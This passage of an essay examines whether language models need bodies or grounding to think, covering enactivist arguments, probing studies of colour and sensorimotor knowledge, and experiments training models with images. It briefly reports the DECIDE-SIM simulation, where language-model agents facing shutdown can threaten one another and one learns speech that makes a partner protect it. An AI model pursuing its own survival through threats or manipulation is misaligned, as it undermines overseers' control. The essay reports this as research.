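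Training on people's ratings of answers does much less to meet the objection, because raters judge an answer without seeing its results, like the expert who only reads the recipe. No training before release can teach a model about the particular company or family it will later work for. Sutton calls this the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is too large for anyone to put all of it into a system in advance. A looped model can adapt by taking notes, though how well notes replace changes to the weights is a separate question. It also often tries something else when it gets an error message, so Sutton goes too far in claiming that models make no changes when something unexpected happens. Silver and Sutton's own definition of learning by trial and error includes adapting within the context window, although the changes a looped model makes this way don't outlast the text.

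Patel's main reply is that imitation gives a system a starting point. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compares human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation. A system that begins with random guesses may never solve a hard problem and so never receive a reward to learn from. AlphaProof supports Patel, because it started from human proofs. Sutton can cite AlphaZero, which beat an earlier program that had learned from human games. But board games suit learning without human examples, since even a beginner playing against itself wins half the time, while a beginner trying to write an operating system gets no such regular reward.

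### Something to lose

A system could learn from its own experience and still have goals only because someone chose its rewards. Enactivists, who regard thinking as an activity by which living things keep themselves going, hold that real goals come from precariousness, the condition of a thing that will fall apart unless it keeps acting. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has to keep rebuilding itself out of what it takes in or die, so sugar is good for the bacterium itself, whatever anyone else thinks of it. A chess program stops when the game ends, and losing does it no harm, so nothing is good or bad for it in this way. Pezzulo and colleagues make the related point that animals have needs from the outset, while developers give AI systems their goals later.

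The cognitive scientists Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann applied this view to language models and concluded that the models lack three things that human speakers have. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, turn the three into conditions that an engineer can check. They write:

SLA(x) := E(x) ∧ LP(x) ∧ Pr(x)

A system x has synthetic linguistic agency if it meets all three conditions at once, as one continuing individual. Embodiment (E) means that the system has a lasting state of its own that limits what it can perceive and do, and that its actions change this state. A simulated body is enough. Linguistic participation (LP) means that the system and a partner keep influencing each other through words or other signs. Precariousness (Pr) means that the system's ability to carry on can decline or end, that its actions affect whether this happens, and that the danger affects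 how it behaves. Chen and Chen use the conditions to sort existing systems. A "no" in the table below can mean that a system partly meets a condition.

| Kind of system | Embodiment | Linguistic participation | Precariousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations | No | No | No |
| Personal agent with a lasting memory | No | Yes | No |
| News recommender that learns from clicks | No | Yes | No |
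| Robot that carries out household tasks | Yes | No | No |
| Conversational agent with a body | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent that keeps an internal variable, such as energy, within limits | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agents in six published simulations, such as DECIDE-SIM | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A personal agent like those that run on OpenClaw belongs in the second row. Its notes change what it says later, but they don't limit what it can perceive or do the way a body would. It also doesn't have to keep itself running.

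Surprisingly, several of the systems in the last row are language models in a loop. DECIDE-SIM is a simulation in which four agents run by language models each have their own supply of power, which shrinks every turn. An agent whose power reaches zero shuts down for good. The agents can talk, threaten one another and transfer power. Chen and Chen built an agent that learned how different ways of speaking affected a partner's willingness to protect it. When they reset its simulated body after each encounter, its words still influenced the partner but no longer affected how long it would survive.

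Many enactivists would probably say that such a system still has nothing to lose. A bacterium makes its own membrane, whereas an agent in DECIDE-SIM has a number that a programmer decided to reduce, and running out of power leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Chen and Chen's conditions are therefore better at describing how an agent with something at stake behaves than at explaining why enactivists think the stake matters. If meeting the conditions is enough for precariousness, a programmer can supply it with a few lines of code. Otherwise, enactivists need to explain which part of a bacterium's self-repair gives it goals, and why a machine couldn't copy that part.

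It is also unclear whether every goal comes from the need to survive. People give up their lives for causes, and someone may put off dinner to finish a crossword. An enactivist can answer that only a creature that had to keep itself alive could have come to care about crosswords. That is plausible as an account of human history, but extending it to all agents requires an argument based on something other than living things.

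### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) try to keep what is right in these views without requiring a body, by which they mean a presence in physical space. In their version of symbol grounding, a system's symbols must have consistent values tied to something outside the symbols, such as a file system or a website. Oren Etzioni defended part of this position against Brooks in the 1990s. In *Intelligence without Robots*, he proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for agents, where experiments cost less than they do with robots.

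Ma and Narayanan define intelligence by four properties and argue that a system can have each of them without a body.

Motivation means that an agent prefers some states to others. Symbols have no order of preference by themselves, so something outside them has to provide one. For animals, survival provides it, and Ma and Narayanan regard survival as only one example of a very difficult and long-lasting goal. A digital goal of similar difficulty would also work. In their view, prediction is the only property that doesn't require grounding, because language models already predict text extremely well from patterns alone. To understand causes, an agent has to act in surroundings that follow consistent rules and see what changes. To learn from experience, it needs a way to tell good results from bad ones and a method for getting more of the good ones, both of which game-playing programs have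 had for decades.

They then imagine a language model that runs on a server, keeps its memory in files and writes its own tools. It has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It looks for work it can sell, such as fixing code or processing data, and builds small programs that it charges people to use. It compares what each method earns and expands the best ones. A person transfers money, passes identity checks and gets through websites that block bots. The person only follows instructions, so all the ideas have to come from the agent.

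Even if a system can have each of the four properties without a body, having all four together might still require one. Someone can travel from London to Edinburgh cheaply by coach or quickly by train, but on a particular day flying might be the only way to get there both cheaply and quickly. Similarly, a chess program learns from experience and a language model predicts text, but combining these abilities with motivation and a grasp of causes might require a body. Ma and Narayanan's imagined agent is meant to fill this gap by having all four properties at once, but they describe what it would do if someone built it as well as possible, which assumes that it can be built. The example makes their conclusion believable without proving it. Looped models that find and complete paid programming work would be better evidence than the argument from separate properties.

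Ma and Narayanan also conclude that intelligence requires grounding, but this claim has a different weakness. They call their four properties a superset of the traits that show intelligence, so anything with all four is intelligent. Such a list can include more than intelligence needs. To show that grounding is necessary, they would have to show that nothing could be intelligent without motivation, an understanding of causes or learning from experience. They come close to making this true by definition, and they admit that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

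Ma and Narayanan's standard for grounding is also low. They count training on people's ratings as a grounded way to tell good from bad. Companies have trained nearly all chatbots this way since 2022, so most commercial models would already have the kind of values that motivation requires. Silver and Sutton deny that such ratings are grounded, for the reason they gave about the cake, and by their standard a model gets these values only when its rewards depend on what its actions caused.

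The money-making agent shows how close some of these positions are. In a footnote, Ma and Narayanan assume that computing and energy cost the agent almost nothing. Without that assumption, the agent would have to earn enough to pay for its own server, and it would shut down permanently if it couldn't. It would then have something much like the precariousness that Chen and Chen require. They might also count it as embodied if its budget and tools limited what it could do and carried over from one day to the next. Ma and Narayanan, who define embodiment differently, would say that it had no body.

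Ma and Narayanan disagree with Spiegel about more than words. They accept that an agent may need a body to develop physical intuition, but argue that it can be intelligent without that intuition. An agent that could earn a living online but could not learn to untie a knot would satisfy them and not Spiegel. It would pursue many goals, but only in digital surroundings. LeCun would object to either side using the word "general", because he thinks human intelligence is specialised for the problems our ancestors faced. People can't smell what a dog smells, and a cheap gadget beats them at chess. If an agent had to cope with every kind of surroundings to count as general, people would fail too, so the disagreement is about how much of the physical world a general agent must be able to handle.

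## What models learn from text about colour, space, touch and movement

Spiegel and LeCun argue that text leaves out much of what people learn by seeing and moving. Researchers have tested parts of this claim by trying to recover how colours relate to one another, where places are and how objects feel from models trained only on text. Text carries a good deal of information about colours and places. The results for touch and movement are weaker and depend heavily on how researchers question the models.

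### How to look for colour in a list of numbers

The numbers in a word's vector have no labels such as "brightness", so researchers need indirect methods. One is to rank pairs of colours by how different they look to people, rank the same pairs by how far apart the vectors for their names are, and check whether the two rankings match. The numbers below are invented.

| Pair of words | Difference people see (0 to 10) | Rank | Distance between vectors | Rank |
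|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, orange | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Blue, green | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Orange, green | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Red, blue | 7 | 4 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Red, green | 8 | 5 | 0.55 | 5 |
| Orange, blue | 9 | 6 | 0.60 | 6 |

A rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n pairs, where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks, the formula is:

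ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Only two pairs swap ranks here, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94. A model can score this high just by placing red closer to orange than to green, and so on. This requires no knowledge of what red looks like.

Another method uses a probe, a simple formula, often a weighted sum, that estimates one property from the vectors. Researchers fit the formula on some words and test it on others. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, 4 and 2 for white, 0 and 1 for black, and 1 and 0 for navy. If people rate the brightness of these colours at 10, 1 and 2, then doubling the first number and adding the second gives all three ratings. Yellow, with the numbers 3 and 2, would get an 8. If people rate yellow at 8.5, the vectors probably carry information about brightness, because nobody used yellow's rating to fit the formula.

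Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a probe can fit its training words by chance, and only its results on new words are evidence that the vectors contain the information. Even good results on new words don't show that the model uses the information when it generates text.

### Colours, directions and places

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues applied both methods to BERT, a 2018 Google model, and other text-only models. They compared the models' vectors for colour words with the colours' positions in a space where distance roughly matches how different colours look to people. The two agreed far better than expected by chance, and better for warm colours than for cool ones.

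Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) asked whether a model could connect such structure to something outside ordinary language. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Patel and Pavlick represented directions with small grids of text characters, in which the position of one special character showed "left" or "northeast". They represented colours with the codes that computers use for amounts of red, green and blue, in which 255, 165, 0 means orange. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that they gave the model 60 colour codes with their names and then asked it to name codes from a different part of the spectrum.

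The web is full of colour codes, so GPT-3 might have memorised them. To check, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the pairs, giving every name a new code but keeping the relations between the colours the same. Knowing these relations would still help the model, even though any codes it had memorised would now be misleading. GPT-3 did better on the rotated colours than when names and codes were paired at random, where it was right 13% of the time.

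Models can have such knowledge without being able to use it reliably. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) asked models for the coordinates of objects on maps whose axes had been swapped or rotated. In this and ten other kinds of task, models did much worse on the altered versions than on the usual ones, though still fairly well.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) looked for geography and history in Meta's Llama 2 models. They fitted probes to the models' vectors for place names and recovered approximate latitudes and longitudes. Other probes recovered when historical figures had died and when books and films had come out. When they left a country out of the fitting, the probe placed its cities less accurately, though still better than chance. Some of the probe's accuracy therefore came from information about which country a city is in. None of this requires sight, since people often mention neighbouring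 towns together and write down which is further north.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a broader range of properties, from speed to size, in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They mainly used the base version of Llama 3 70B. They gave the model a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and took the vector it had computed just before naming the moon. These vectors let them predict people's ratings well for 48 of 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals and speed.

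In another of their tests, people had seen pictures of three objects and chosen the odd one out. The vectors led to the same choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and a ceiling of about 68%, since people disagree among themselves. The vectors did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. This is consistent with the earlier results on colour, which concerned how colours such as red and orange relate to each other, not what colour a particular object is. People often compare colours in words, but they seldom write that a spatula is black.

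### What people born blind know about appearance

Studying blind people is another way to check how much language can teach about appearance. Many know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. They also share some associations with sighted people that nobody sets out to teach. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

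Blind people's knowledge of how particular things look is patchier. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another experiment, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to group them. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of manufactured things whose colour has no function.

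Tests of language models gave similar results, although they used different models. BERT and GPT-3 captured how colours relate to one another, while Llama 3 did worst when people had compared objects by colour or texture. The similarity suggests that the gap comes partly from what people put into words. But as Harnad pointed out, blind people can also draw on their other senses. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people used gestures less often than sighted people to depict animals and objects too big to handle, but there was no such difference for objects they could pick up.

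### Ratings of 4,442 words by people and models

The most thorough comparison across the senses is by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had four models rate 4,442 words and compared the models' ratings with people's. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had learned only from text, while OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro had also learned from images.

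The human ratings came from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on features such as how pleasant, how exciting and how easy to picture they are. Xu and colleagues used seven of these features and called them non-sensorimotor. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what each word refers to through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. The sixth sense is interoception, or feelings from inside the body such as hunger. "Thunder", for example, would get a high rating for hearing and a low one for taste. Psychologists call averages of such ratings sensorimotor norms.

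Xu and colleagues gave the models nearly the same instructions as the people. They changed "you" to "human beings" because asking the models how far they experienced something by touch kept producing the reply that they had no body. The test therefore measures how well a model can report human experience, and a high score would not mean that the model has such experience.

When ratings were averaged, the models matched people well on most of the non-sensorimotor features. GPT-3.5's pleasantness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with people's. Agreement was weaker for the senses and weakest overall for movement.

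People disagree with each other, so Xu and colleagues then compared the models with individuals. For each model and feature, they asked whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. Four models and seven features give 28 comparisons, and the comparisons for the other groups are counted the same way.

| Kind of feature | Comparisons | No evidence that the model agreed with people less than they agreed with each other | Of these, how many were GPT-4 |
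|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7 features) | 28 | 16 | 7 |
| Senses (6 features) | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Movement (5 features) | 20 | 2 | 2 |

The share falls from 57% to 17% to 10%. Only GPT-4, of the four models, had any successes on the senses and movement, with six. The standard is also lenient. Individual ratings are noisy, so a model whose answers lie near the average can agree with a typical person better than a second person would. GPT-4 did this for sight, touch and movements of the hand and arm.

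Xu and colleagues also compared the similarity of words, as with the colour words, but used all the features of each kind (non-sensorimotor, sensory or movement) together. For example, "pasta" and "roses" both smell strongly, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance are included. The decline was less regular in this comparison. For the two OpenAI models, agreement was almost as good for sensory features as for non-sensorimotor ones, but dropped sharply for movement. For the two Google models, it dropped for sensory features and stayed about as low for movement.

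Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement may be poor because people describe movements less often than sights and sounds, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. The ratings can't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because more text about movement would help if the first is right.

### Whether images made the difference

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most in the features that correlate with sight in people's ratings, such as how easy a word is to picture. The strength of this correlation accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across features, compared with 26% between PaLM 2 and Gemini. Xu and colleagues conclude that training on images probably brings a model closer to people, and that some of the benefit spreads from sight to touch, because people see most of the things they touch.

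The comparison can't isolate the effect of images because GPT-4 was also newer and generally more capable than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI has never published in detail how it trained either one. GPT-3.5 was already close to people on pleasantness, which left little room to improve on a feature that has little to do with sight. Gemini had also trained on images, yet it didn't meet the individual standard on any sense or movement. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which handles only text, did about as well as GPT-4, so images may not have been necessary for GPT-4's scores. All four main models are now old, and Xu and colleagues collected the OpenAI ratings in May and June 2023.

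Captioned photographs evidently teach models some visual properties much better than others, which is another reason not to expect too much from images. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) tested ImageBind, a Meta model that learned to match images with text and sounds, on pairs of sentences that imply something about an object without stating it. For instance, a nail hammered into a wall is horizontal, and one hammered into a floor is vertical. ImageBind tended to match sentences with pictures of the implied colour and shape, but it did not do so for orientation, apparent size or the loudness of a sound.

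### Information that a model has but doesn't use

A model may score low on a rating task because it lacks the information or because the task doesn't elicit it. Probes can help distinguish these cases. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, fitted probes to word vectors from BERT and two even simpler systems, all trained only on text. They used 34,110 words and phrases from the Lancaster Norms, with ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. Guessing the average for each feature gave a mean squared error of 0.028, and the probes reduced this to about 0.016. The probes were more accurate than the averages on all eleven features, including the five for movement.

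Gupta and colleagues also had 281 students match nonsense words to senses. For example, the probe linked "crilollering" strongly to hearing. The students' choices followed the probe's predictions for six of the eleven features, including hearing and hand movements, but not for touch or smell.

In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) measured how well the probes ranked words on eleven features. The rank correlation was highest for sight (0.78) and lowest for taste (0.39), with an average of 0.62. The probes made their smallest errors on taste and smell, but this doesn't show that text teaches these best. Over 80% of the words scored below 1 out of 5 on both, so a guess close to zero was rarely far off. People rated the taste of breakfast at 4.5, and the probe predicted 3.0. For sight, the figures were 3.6 and 3.3.

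PaLM 2's ratings of movement were almost unrelated to those of individual people, but simple probes could recover some information about movement from much older and smaller text-only systems. The probes had an advantage because they were fitted to people's ratings, while PaLM 2 was given no such examples.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, took a full language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, trained it further on people's sensorimotor ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. Its score in a similarity comparison with people rose from 0.192 to 0.724. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.577 on the English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the score for movement also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

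The extra training contained no ratings of the test words, so it could hardly have taught the model what each of them feels or sounds like. The model probably already had much of this information and learned to apply it to the question. Before the training, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for sight correlated slightly negatively with people's, although it can take in images. Another version, trained on multiple-choice questions about the senses, improved very little on the ratings, so skill at one kind of question about the senses does not automatically transfer to another.

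A looped model mostly generates text without being asked to rate anything, so it also matters which features it mentions unprompted. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the models rated nouns on 14 features such as colour, taste and emotion, the best model's average correlation with people was 0.76, against an estimated limit of 0.87 set by how far people agree with each other. The sensory features remained the weakest. When the models were asked for whatever came to mind for an abstract word, the best correlation was 0.38, against a limit of about 0.97.

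The instructions gave "hug, friends, joy, sun" as example answers for "sympathy". About a third of people's answers refer to emotions or inner states. Models give fewer of these and more words that are only associated with the original word in language. They mention sensations and movements about as often as people do, but for different words. Larger models did better at the ratings but not at this task. Part of the difference between models and people comes from training after text prediction, since two base models were somewhat closer to people than their chat versions. Models that could take in images did no better than similar text-only ones. Chlapanis and colleagues call the difference a grounding gap, but it could also be a matter of style, since a model that writes about sympathy like a dictionary can still predict that a grieving friend may want a hug.

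### Pineapples, elbows and the number seven

Questions with right answers avoid some of the problems with ratings. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions for *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* that a person should be able to answer by imagining a sensation or a movement. For example, a model must pick which of four fruits has the roughest skin (the pineapple), or whether a person standing with their hands behind their back has their elbows above or below their hips. All the questions were text, so models without vision could attempt them.

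Yang and colleagues compared 30 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on this test and a second one. Seven graduate students answered 86% of the questions correctly, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69%. Developers had built four vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, directly from text-only models that were also in the test.

| Text-only model | Score | Vision-language model built from it | Score |
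|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63.9% |

The average gain was 2.3 percentage points, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the vision-language models had no clear advantage. All four did score higher, so images may have helped slightly, but the gain is tiny compared with the gap between the models' scores and people's.

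The models' weakness was also specific to visual questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on these and the students 85%, while on hearing, touch, taste and smell it scored 92% and the students 88%. The hardest visual questions asked about the results of turning or folding something, such as which way the opening of a 7 faces after a turn of 45 degrees, or about the positions of parts of the body. People have often written that pineapples are rough, but few have described which way a rotated 7 faces, so a model has to work out the answer. Models have since become much better at reasoning through several steps before they answer, which is another reason the scores are out of date.

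In the second test, a model's vector for a word had to be closer to a synonym than to an opposite. BERT did best overall, with 72%, and CLIP, which learned from photographs with captions, did best on visual words, with 75%. Several models placed "dry" closer to "wet" than to "waterless". "Dry" and "wet" appear in the same sentences about towels, so a system that learns from contexts can easily treat them as similar in meaning, while people also know from touch how wet and dry towels differ.

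### Rating an egg and picking one up

Sensorimotor norms record how strongly people connect a word with a sense or a part of the body, but not what the thing feels like or how to move. An egg and a golf ball could get the same ratings for touch and for the hand, even though gripping an egg as tightly as a golf ball would break it. Tying a knot and typing a letter both involve the hands, but the norms do not describe how the movements differ. Even someone who has never played the piano will rate it highly for the hand.

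A model could therefore match the norms perfectly and still be unable to handle objects. To pick up an egg, a system has to judge its position, close its fingers with a suitable force, and correct the grip within a fraction of a second if the shell starts to slip. The right force depends on the particular egg and fingers, so it can't be found in ratings averaged over thousands of people. Answering questions about elbows comes closer, because it requires working out how parts of a body fit together, but a correct answer is still a description. Many people can explain how to ride a bicycle without being able to ride one. Chalmers allows for this by counting a text-only thinker's concept of riding a bicycle as partial.

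Conversely, a robot's gripper can hold an egg safely without having a word for eggs. It needs only a touch sensor and a rule to tighten slightly whenever the egg slips.

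## Whether training on images improves reasoning in text

A model trained on photographs can answer questions about them, but it is less obvious that the training also helps with questions asked entirely in words, such as which way someone faces after turning left twice. It should help if text leaves out as much of the physical world as Spiegel and LeCun believe. Chalmers would expect images to help only through the extra information they carry.

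Comparing finished products provides little evidence about the effect of images, because developers change a model's size, training text and later training at the same time as they add images. Yang and colleagues compared pairs in which one model was built from the other, but even these pairs differ in training text. Developers turn a text-only model into a vision-language model by training it further on captions and written questions about pictures. The average gain of 2.3 percentage points could therefore have come from the additional text. A cleaner test would compare two models trained on the same text, with only one also trained on the images.

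### Pictures or blanks

In October 2026, Wu, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent ran this test in *More Than Seeing* (2026). They trained twelve models from scratch, two at each of six sizes. Both models in a pair read the same text in the same order, with the same settings. One also received the images that went with some of the text. For the other, the researchers replaced the vector for every square of every image with one fixed vector that carried no content. These vectors took up as much room as the images, so each word had the same position in both models' input.

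The models had between 71 million and 3 billion active parameters. Each token passes through only part of the network, and the active parameters are the weights used for that token. The training material consisted of about 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion tokens of image-linked material (captioned pictures and illustrated documents from the web). Leaving out all the image-linked material would have been simpler, but it would have removed the captions as well as the pictures.

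The training loss counted only errors in predicting text, so neither model learned to predict images. An image could affect the weights only by helping the model predict words.

Wu and colleagues measured the benefit of the pictures as a relative gap:

gap = (L_blank − L_image) / L_image

L is the loss, the average error per text token. If the model with pictures had a loss of 2.50 and its twin 2.70, the gap would be 0.20/2.50, or 8%. A gap of zero means the pictures made no difference.

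On plain text, the gap stayed between −0.095% and +0.128%, averaging −0.006%. On image-linked text, it grew from 3.35% to 8.09% as training compute increased. According to the fitted curve, ten times as much compute makes this second gap about 1.8 times as large.

The growing gap shows that larger, longer-trained models get more out of a picture in their input, but not that they reason better without one. A model given a picture of a bus can predict the word "bus" in the caption more reliably than its twin without the picture. The flat result on plain text does not rule out better spatial reasoning, because loss is an average over every kind of token and very few sentences depend on knowing where things are. A model could become much better at directions without visibly changing the average.

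Tests of particular abilities are more informative. The largest model trained on both images and text averaged 46.3% on 15 general text benchmarks, and its text-only counterpart averaged 45.8%. The model trained on images did better at coding, general understanding and everyday common sense, but the text-only model did better on a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles, scoring 45.0% to 40.8%.

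### Mazes and towers described in words

Wu and colleagues then gave the models 15 text-only spatial tests. The table shows the average scores at the end of training.

| Active parameters | Trained with pictures | Trained with blanks | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 15.41% | 15.10% | +0.31 |
| 128 million | 24.28% | 20.66% | +3.62 |
| 340 million | 25.01% | 25.03% | −0.02 |
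| 590 million | 28.13% | 26.97% | +1.16 |
| 874 million | 30.27% | 29.05% | +1.22 |
| 3 billion | 44.25% | 39.87% | +4.38 |

Model size mattered much more than pictures. The models trained with blanks gained almost 25 points between the smallest size and the largest, while pictures added about 4 points at the largest size. The benefit of pictures also doesn't rise steadily with size, so the last row is not a safe basis for predicting the benefit in a model a hundred times larger.

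The tests fall into six groups, and Wu and colleagues looked at how each group's scores developed while the largest pair was training.

| Group | What a typical task requires | Final score with pictures | Final score with blanks | Average difference during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Finding or counting objects in a described scene | 40.0% | 33.5% | +2.9 |
| Navigation | Following a route or solving a maze drawn in text characters | 44.6% | 42.0% | +3.0 |
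| Symbolic planning | Listing the moves that build a tower of blocks | 27.6% | 21.0% | +5.2 |
| Spatial relations | Working out where one object is relative to another | 44.0% | 41.2% | Within 0.6 of zero |
| Geometry | Naming a shape from coordinates, or finding an angle or length | 48.1% | 44.0% | Within 0.6 of zero |
| Physical common sense | Choosing a sensible way to do an everyday task | 61.2% | 57.5% | Within 0.6 of zero |

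The model with pictures finished ahead in all six groups, but it kept a clear average lead during training only in localisation, navigation and symbolic planning. Wu and colleagues suggest that these tasks require a model to represent an arrangement and update it, whereas rules and facts stated in language help a great deal with the others. They identified this pattern only after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that the groups overlap. Working out where one object lies relative to another also seems to require representing an arrangement, yet the pictures made little lasting difference there.

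The block-building test shows most clearly what changed. The model gets a list of loose blocks and a target tower, and must write out every move. An answer counts only if every move is legal and the final tower is correct. On problems with three or four blocks, the largest model trained on images succeeded 67% of the time and its text-only counterpart about 50%. With five to twelve blocks, they succeeded 17% and 13% of the time.

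The two models also failed differently. In one problem with ten blocks, the model trained with blanks made only legal moves but stopped after stacking three blocks. The model trained with pictures built the whole tower from the bottom up in 18 moves. Across all the problems, the model trained with blanks produced 1,121 legal plans that missed the goal, compared with 523 for the model trained with pictures. But the latter broke the rules about twice as often, for instance by trying to pick up a block with another on top. It seems to have represented the finished tower better without learning to check each step.

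A correct final answer does not always come from correct spatial reasoning. In one task, a walker among named objects moves right, down, right, up and left. The model with pictures named the correct destination, although its explanation replaced the step down with another step to the right. The researchers examined 27 accepted answers from models of all sizes and found 13 with a consistent explanation and nine with a serious error.

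The researchers also trained each model only once, and scores on the block test varied widely. Near the end of training, the largest model with blanks scored 5.9% in one saved version and 21.0% in the next. Averaged over all 13 tested versions, the largest model's lead on the spatial tests was about 1.9 points rather than 4.4, and in three of them its twin matched or slightly beat it. Pictures probably help with spatial questions in text, since the lead recurs at several model sizes and through most of training, but repeated runs could easily change the estimated size of the benefit.

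### What happens when images come on top of the text

An earlier study by the same group, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, July 2026), kept the plain text at 250 billion tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of image-linked material. Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks stayed about the same. On two spatial tests in text, one about mazes and one about maps, the models with the added material did better, and their lead grew with model size. Those models got extra captions as well as extra pictures, so the results don't show which of them helped. In the October experiment, both models got the captions, and at the largest size the one trained with pictures still scored higher, by 4.4 points on the mazes and 1.3 on the maps.

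The July study also found that a multimodal model needs more total computing power to predict plain text as well as a text-only model does.

| Image-linked tokens for every 100 text tokens | Extra computing needed to match the text-only model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 9.8% |
| 30 | 16.9% |

If the image-linked material did not help with plain text, the last row would be 30%. The estimate is lower because a model trained on the mixture needs about 10% less computing on plain text to reach the same loss, and 0.9 × 1.3 is about 1.17. Most of this saving probably comes from the words around the pictures, because replacing the pictures with blanks in October left the loss on plain text unchanged at the same mixture.

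*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Meta and New York University with LeCun among its senior authors, separated pictures from captions in another way. Tong and colleagues trained models that generate images as well as text. They compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models given the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other material. Adding video without captions slightly improved the prediction of web text, but adding captioned images made it worse. Tong and colleagues blame the captions, which are written in a different style from most web pages. The captions least like ordinary web text worsened prediction the most. All the mixtures did slightly worse than text alone on a second, less familiar collection of writing.

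Training on text helped with images much more clearly than training on images helped with text. When Tong and colleagues kept the amount of visual training fixed and added text, the models consistently generated better images. Part of the reason is that the image tests start from a written request, so a model that reads better has an advantage. Text also helped models answer questions about pictures. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of text did better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. Using captioned images or video instead of the text had the same effect.

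This study hardly conflicts with the one from October. It measured the effect of vision on language mainly by how well models predicted text, and Wu and colleagues found no difference there either. A benefit confined to tasks with mazes and blocks would not have shown up in that measure.

### Whether the two models had equal information

Chalmers expects two models to do equally well on text tasks only if they have the same information, and none of these experiments meets that condition. In the October study, both models got the same text, but one got blanks in place of the pictures and nothing to make up for the missing information. If the pictures contained spatial facts that the captions left out, Chalmers too would expect the model that saw them to do better. The 4-point gain on spatial tests therefore doesn't count against his prediction, and the unchanged loss on plain text doesn't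 confirm it.

A fair test would give the second model every colour value as text, which is hard to do at this scale. A small picture has about 150,000 colour values, and the models in the October study could take in 4,096 tokens at a time. Even at one token per value, that picture would fill the context window more than 36 times.

The closest comparison to one with equal information uses scientific documents. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) compares models trained further on images of pages with models trained on text extracted from the same pages. The models trained on images reasoned better on scientific questions asked only in text. The paper attributes this gain to the information lost when text is extracted, and the benefit was largest for pages with a lot of structure, which plain text preserves badly. Because the extracted text contained less information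 than the images, the result does not show that having a sense improves reasoning, and so does not contradict Chalmers as it first appears to.

The experiments bear more directly on Spiegel's and LeCun's claim that text leaves things out. Training on pictures improved performance on text-only spatial tasks, so the text had not supplied everything these models could use. But the models given blanks instead of pictures also became much better at the same tasks as they got larger. They learned this from words, including captions by people who had seen the pictures.

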